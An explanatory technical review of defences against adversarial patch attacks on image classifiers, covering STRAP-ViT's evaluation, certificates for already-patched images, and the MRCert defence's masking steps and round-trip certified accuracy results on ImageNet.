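*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks still substantially bypassed many newer defences. It tested systems that locate objects in a scene, a different task from ImageNet classification. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender held up better than a similar defence, which the paper attributes to DIFFender's use of randomness. Randomness makes a successful patch harder to find, but it does not prove that none exists.

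### Tests of defences without a certificate

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent uncertified defence for ImageNet. It works inside a vision transformer, which turns each 16×16-pixel square of the image into a list of numbers. STRAP-ViT compares each list with what is normal for clean images and selects the most unusual squares, usually two to eight. It then changes their numbers with a random combination of three transformations, which is meant to destroy the patch's effect. It needs no extra training.

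They tested it with ViT-B, which labels 80.5% of benign images correctly without the defence and 80.1% with it. The attacks in the table include Brown and colleagues' universal patch; LAVAN, which makes a patch for each image; and GDPA, which uses a second network to choose the patch and its position. The figures are accuracy on ImageNet under attack.

| Attack | 40-pixel patch, no defence | 40-pixel patch, STRAP-ViT | 50-pixel patch, no defence | 50-pixel patch, STRAP-ViT |
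|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patch | 3.6% | 78.8% | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LAVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% | 12.9% | 76.1% |

These results look excellent, but so did the first results for Local Gradient Smoothing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore also tried an adaptive attack. They optimised the patch to survive all three transformations and required it to look no more unusual than the most unusual square of the clean image. Accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. If that means percentage points, accuracy could have dropped to 65.5%, a loss almost nine times that caused by the universal patch of 40 pixels. They don't report the patch size or the number of steps, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

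A 40-pixel patch touches at least nine squares, more than STRAP-ViT usually changes. Instead of keeping the whole patch inconspicuous, an attacker could make part of it very conspicuous, so that the defence changes those squares, and optimise the rest to fool the classifier. The paper doesn't report an attack of this kind.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that STRAP-ViT outperforms earlier defences from a comparison that mixes two measures under the heading of robust accuracy. STRAP-ViT's 78.8% is its accuracy under a single attack with a 40-pixel patch. The figures for PatchCleanser (62.1%), ECViT (41.7%) and Smoothed ViT (39%) are certified accuracies, which hold against every patch of 32 pixels. PatchCleanser would probably also score well above 62.1% under the same attack with masks of the right size.

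The same comparison reports 70.6% accuracy under attack for Local Gradient Smoothing. Six years earlier, Chiang and colleagues had reduced the defense's accuracy to 14% with a patch of nearly the same size. The classifiers differ, but an adaptive attack would very likely lower the newer figure too.

Some of the other STRAP-ViT results contain errors. For DinoV2, a different vision transformer, the paper reports a top-five accuracy of 100.3% on attacked images, which is impossible. It also reports tests with two, three and four patches per image, but all 24 accuracies are identical to those for GDPA with a single patch of 40, 45 and 50 pixels. One set was probably copied over the other. If the multi-patch results are the wrong ones, the only remaining evidence for multiple patches is the test with five patches of 25 pixels, in which STRAP-ViT raised accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%.

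## Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

The user of a deployed classifier wants to know whether the label of each new image is safe to act on. They can't infer this from a high certified accuracy, because the image may already carry a patch, and they can't tell whether the defence could have certified the original image.

The image also arrives without a true label, but not having the benign image is a bigger problem. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues define certified recovery without the true label, as the guarantee that D(*x*′) = D(*x*) for every patched version *x*′ of *x*. This guarantee is still defined in terms of the benign image *x*, which the user of a deployed system may never see.

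### From the received image back to the original

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, found a way to reason about an original image when only a possibly patched version is available. Their paper is about labelling every pixel of an image, but the argument works just as well for classifying whole images.

Let *r* be the received image and *x* the original without a patch. If *r* carries a patch, the two images differ only inside one allowed region. Putting the original pixels back into that region would turn *r* into *x*, so *x* belongs to A(*r*), just as *r* belongs to A(*x*). Now suppose the defence can prove that no further patch would change the label of *r*:

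D(*z*) = D(*r*) for every *z* in A(*r*).

The original *x* is one of these *z*, so D(*x*) = D(*r*), and the user knows that any patch on the image has not changed the label. This holds only if *r* carries at most one patch of an allowed size. If the object has two stickers on it, *x* may lie outside A(*r*).

The argument fails for detection defences. A detection certificate for *r* would prove only that the defence raises a warning on any image in A(*r*) that it labels differently from *r*. The original might be such an image, and the user can't run the defence on it to find out.

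The argument applies directly to voting defences, since anyone can count the votes for *r* and check that the lead exceeds 2Δ. These defences have low clean accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a masking defence to which the argument would also apply.

### Why PatchCleanser's check fails on a fooled image

To apply PatchCleanser's two-mask check to an unlabelled image, Zhou and colleagues replace the true label with the base model's label for the whole image:

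*f*(*r* ⊙ *M*₀ ⊙ *M*₁) = *f*(*r*) for all masks *M*₀ and *M*₁ in the set.

Suppose *x* passes this check, and an attacker then adds a patch to produce an image *r* with *f*(*r*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Some mask *M*\* hides the patch, so *r* ⊙ *M*\* is identical to *x* ⊙ *M*\*. The base model labels this masked image *f*(*x*), because *x* passed. But *r* can pass only if the same masked image is labeled *f*(*r*), so *r* always fails. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for *r*, but without a certificate.

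The proof depends on the comparison with the whole image, which PatchCleanser never classifies. A looser check, requiring only that the masked copies agree with one another, would also be sound. It could certify *r* if the patch fooled the base model on the whole image but on none of the masked copies. Such a patch would be weak, and an attacker could block the certificate by changing the model's label for a single masked copy.

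Setting up PatchCleanser for two patches doesn't solve the problem either. Its check would use more masks, but it would still require matching predictions on copies of the image in which the first patch is visible.

### How MRCert chooses the number of masks

MRCert, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, applies a different test depending on how the masked copies behave. It finds a label in four steps:

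1. Label all copies with two masks. If they all agree with the whole image, return that label. The image looks benign.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks. If there is one, return the label of that copy. The image looks as if it has one patch.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose copy keeps its label under any two further masks, and return that label. The image looks as if it has two patches.
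4. If no such pair exists, return the label of the whole image.

The same mask may appear more than once in a test, so a test with two masks includes every single mask as well.

Step 3 is needed even though the threat model allows only one patch. If *r* already has a patch, A(*r*) includes images with a second one. To certify *r*, MRCert has to return the same label for all of those too.

A certificate requires one more mask than the step that produced the label:

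| Label comes from | Condition for a certificate |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | Every copy with three masks has the label of the whole image |
| Step 2 | Some singly masked copy keeps its label under any three further masks |
| Step 3 or 4 | No certificate |

For example, a photograph of a banana might carry a patch that makes the base model classify it as "toaster". The model labels the copy whose mask hides the patch "banana", so step 1 fails. If that copy is still labelled "banana" under every choice of two further masks, step 2 returns "banana". If the label also holds under every choice of three, the user gets a certificate that MRCert would have labelled the original, unpatched photograph "banana".

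To see why the certificate from step 2 is sound, let *K* be the mask that passed and *L* its label. Suppose an attacker adds another patch to *r*, and let *M*\* be a mask that hides the new patch. Any copy that includes both *K* and *M*\* is the same as before the new patch, so it has the label *L*, even with two more masks on top. Each step must therefore return *L* if it returns anything:

- **Step 1** needs all copies with two masks to agree, and the copy with *K* and *M*\* has the label *L*.
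- **Step 2** needs a label that survives any two further masks, and *K* and *M*\* could be those two.
- **Step 3** has the same requirement for a pair of masks. The search cannot fail, because *K* and *M*\* themselves pass if no earlier step has returned a label.

The proof for step 1's certificate follows the same pattern with one mask fewer.

PatchCleanser's second round adds only one more mask, which would not be enough for an image with two patches. The first mask might miss both patches, and the second could hide only one. The attacker could then use the visible patch to keep the classifier predicting the same wrong label across the masked copies. If the second round added two more masks, at least one copy would have both patches hidden.

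The steps reliably identify the number of patches only for images that pass a stricter test with four masks. A difficult photograph with no patch may reach step 2 or 3 because some masks hide the object.

### Round-trip certified accuracy

Ordinary certified accuracy doesn't show how often a patched image would get a certificate. Researchers can't measure this by attacking a test set, because a different patch might have prevented the certificate. Yatsura and colleagues therefore proposed checking each benign image against two patches, one that the image may already carry and a further one that the certificate must rule out. In a small trial with patches covering 0.1% of the image, they certified the correct label for 42.0% of pixels in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes.

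Zhou and colleagues call the corresponding measure for whole images round-trip certified accuracy. It is the share of all benign test images that the defence labels correctly and for which it can prove that the image and every patched version would be certified with the same label. MRCert proves this by checking that every copy with four masks gets the same label as the whole image. One mask hides the attacker's patch, and the certificate in step 2 needs three more. Nobody knows in advance which mask will hide the patch, so every combination of four must pass.

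Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE and a strip-voting defence on the ImageNet validation set. MRCert and PatchCURE used the same trained base model.

| Patch side | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
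| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps almost all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy because most benign images get their label in step 1. Its certified accuracy is lower because it generally needs agreement under three masks instead of two.

Round-trip accuracy falls so steeply at 32 pixels because the base model divides the image into 14 strips, each 16 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch can affect two strips, so four masks can hide 8 of the 14. A 32-pixel patch can affect three, so four masks can hide 12, and the classifier may have to recognise the object from a seventh of the image. A 48-pixel patch can affect four strips, so four masks could hide the entire image.

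Voting has a similar limit. A patch can reduce the top label's lead by up to 2Δ, and the patched image still needs a lead of more than 2Δ to be certified, so a lead of more than 4Δ on the benign image is enough. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, that means a lead of more than 200 out of 224 votes. With the same strips and a patch wider than 37 pixels, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

MRCert might certify many more images with a different base model. Its round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for certifying an image against two patches. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues certified 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches, more than double MRCert's 15.6%. Their base model used square regions of 32 by 32 pixels and had a clean accuracy of 72.0%. Zhou and colleagues say that this model can't handle two patches because the masks would hide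 everything. This seems mistaken, because a 32-pixel patch affects at most four of the 49 squares and four masks hide at most 16 of them.

Strips keep the computation manageable. With PatchCURE's usual spacing, 12 masks cover every position of a 32-pixel patch, and there are 793 ways to combine up to four of them. PatchCleanser's 36 masks would give 66,711 combinations. MRCert also runs the first half of the network only once per image. Certifying the whole validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card.

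### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random ImageNet images, using the same numbers of starts and steps as in their HiCert tests, and kept the worst patched version of each. They report adversarial certified accuracy, which is how often the defence returns the true label with a certificate on the attacked images that the base model mislabels.

| Measure on attacked images | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels |
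|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label returned | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| True label returned with a certificate | 44.2% | 12.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial certified accuracy | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

With 16-pixel patches, the base model mislabelled 427 of the 500 attacked images, and MRCert returned the true label with a certificate for about 150 of them. With 32-pixel patches, it mislabelled all 500, and MRCert certified the true label for 124.

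PatchCURE's adversarial certified accuracy is zero by definition, because the metric counts only images that the base model mislabels, and PatchCURE can certify only the label that the base model gives the whole image. Its check passes only if every masked copy gets that same label.

PatchCURE nevertheless returned the true label more often than MRCert, by 13.2 points for 32-pixel patches. It is the better choice for a system that must act on every image and does not need certificates. MRCert suits a system that can send uncertified images to a person, though that person would have many to review. Even without attacks, 29% of the images that MRCert labels correctly have no certificate against a 16-pixel patch, and 51% have none against a 32-pixel patch.

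Round-trip certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of attacked images that get the true label with a certificate. Consistent with the theory, the measured shares of 44.2% and 24.8% are above their respective bounds of 38.7% and 15.6%. The attack targeted only the base model, so an attacker who tried to prevent certificates could probably push these shares closer to the bounds.

### When a certified label is wrong

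The certificate proves that D(*r*) = D(*x*), so the received image has the label that the defence would give the original. If the defence mislabels the original, it can certify the same wrong label for the received image. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) note an extreme case in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, where a classifier that gives every input the same label is always certifiably robust.

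MRCert can certify a wrong label even when the base model classifies the unmasked, benign image correctly. For example, HiCert could not certify the "flagpole" photograph because it also shows a church. With a mask over the flag, the base model might predict "church" and keep that prediction under any three further masks. MRCert would then return "church" in step 2, with a certificate.

Zhou and colleagues use this problem to argue against voting, which mislabels 28.6% of benign images. MRCert mislabels 18.7%, so it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An attacker could look for an object that the system already mislabels, with a certificate for the wrong label, and would not need a patch.

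The published figures don't show how many certificates are for wrong labels. Even if MRCert certified every benign image that it mislabels, 76% of its certificates on benign images would be for correct labels at 16 pixels, and 68% at 32 pixels. The true percentages are probably much higher, because the label of a misclassified image tends to change when masks cover parts of the image.

Balcan and colleagues' method can guarantee that a label is correct, even if an attacker has altered the input by less than a stated amount. The guarantee holds only if the true labelling rule belongs to a family of rules known in advance, such as those that separate classes with a straight boundary. Nobody has such a family for ImageNet's thousand classes, so a certificate for a received photograph can rule out the effect of a patch but not the classifier's own mistakes.
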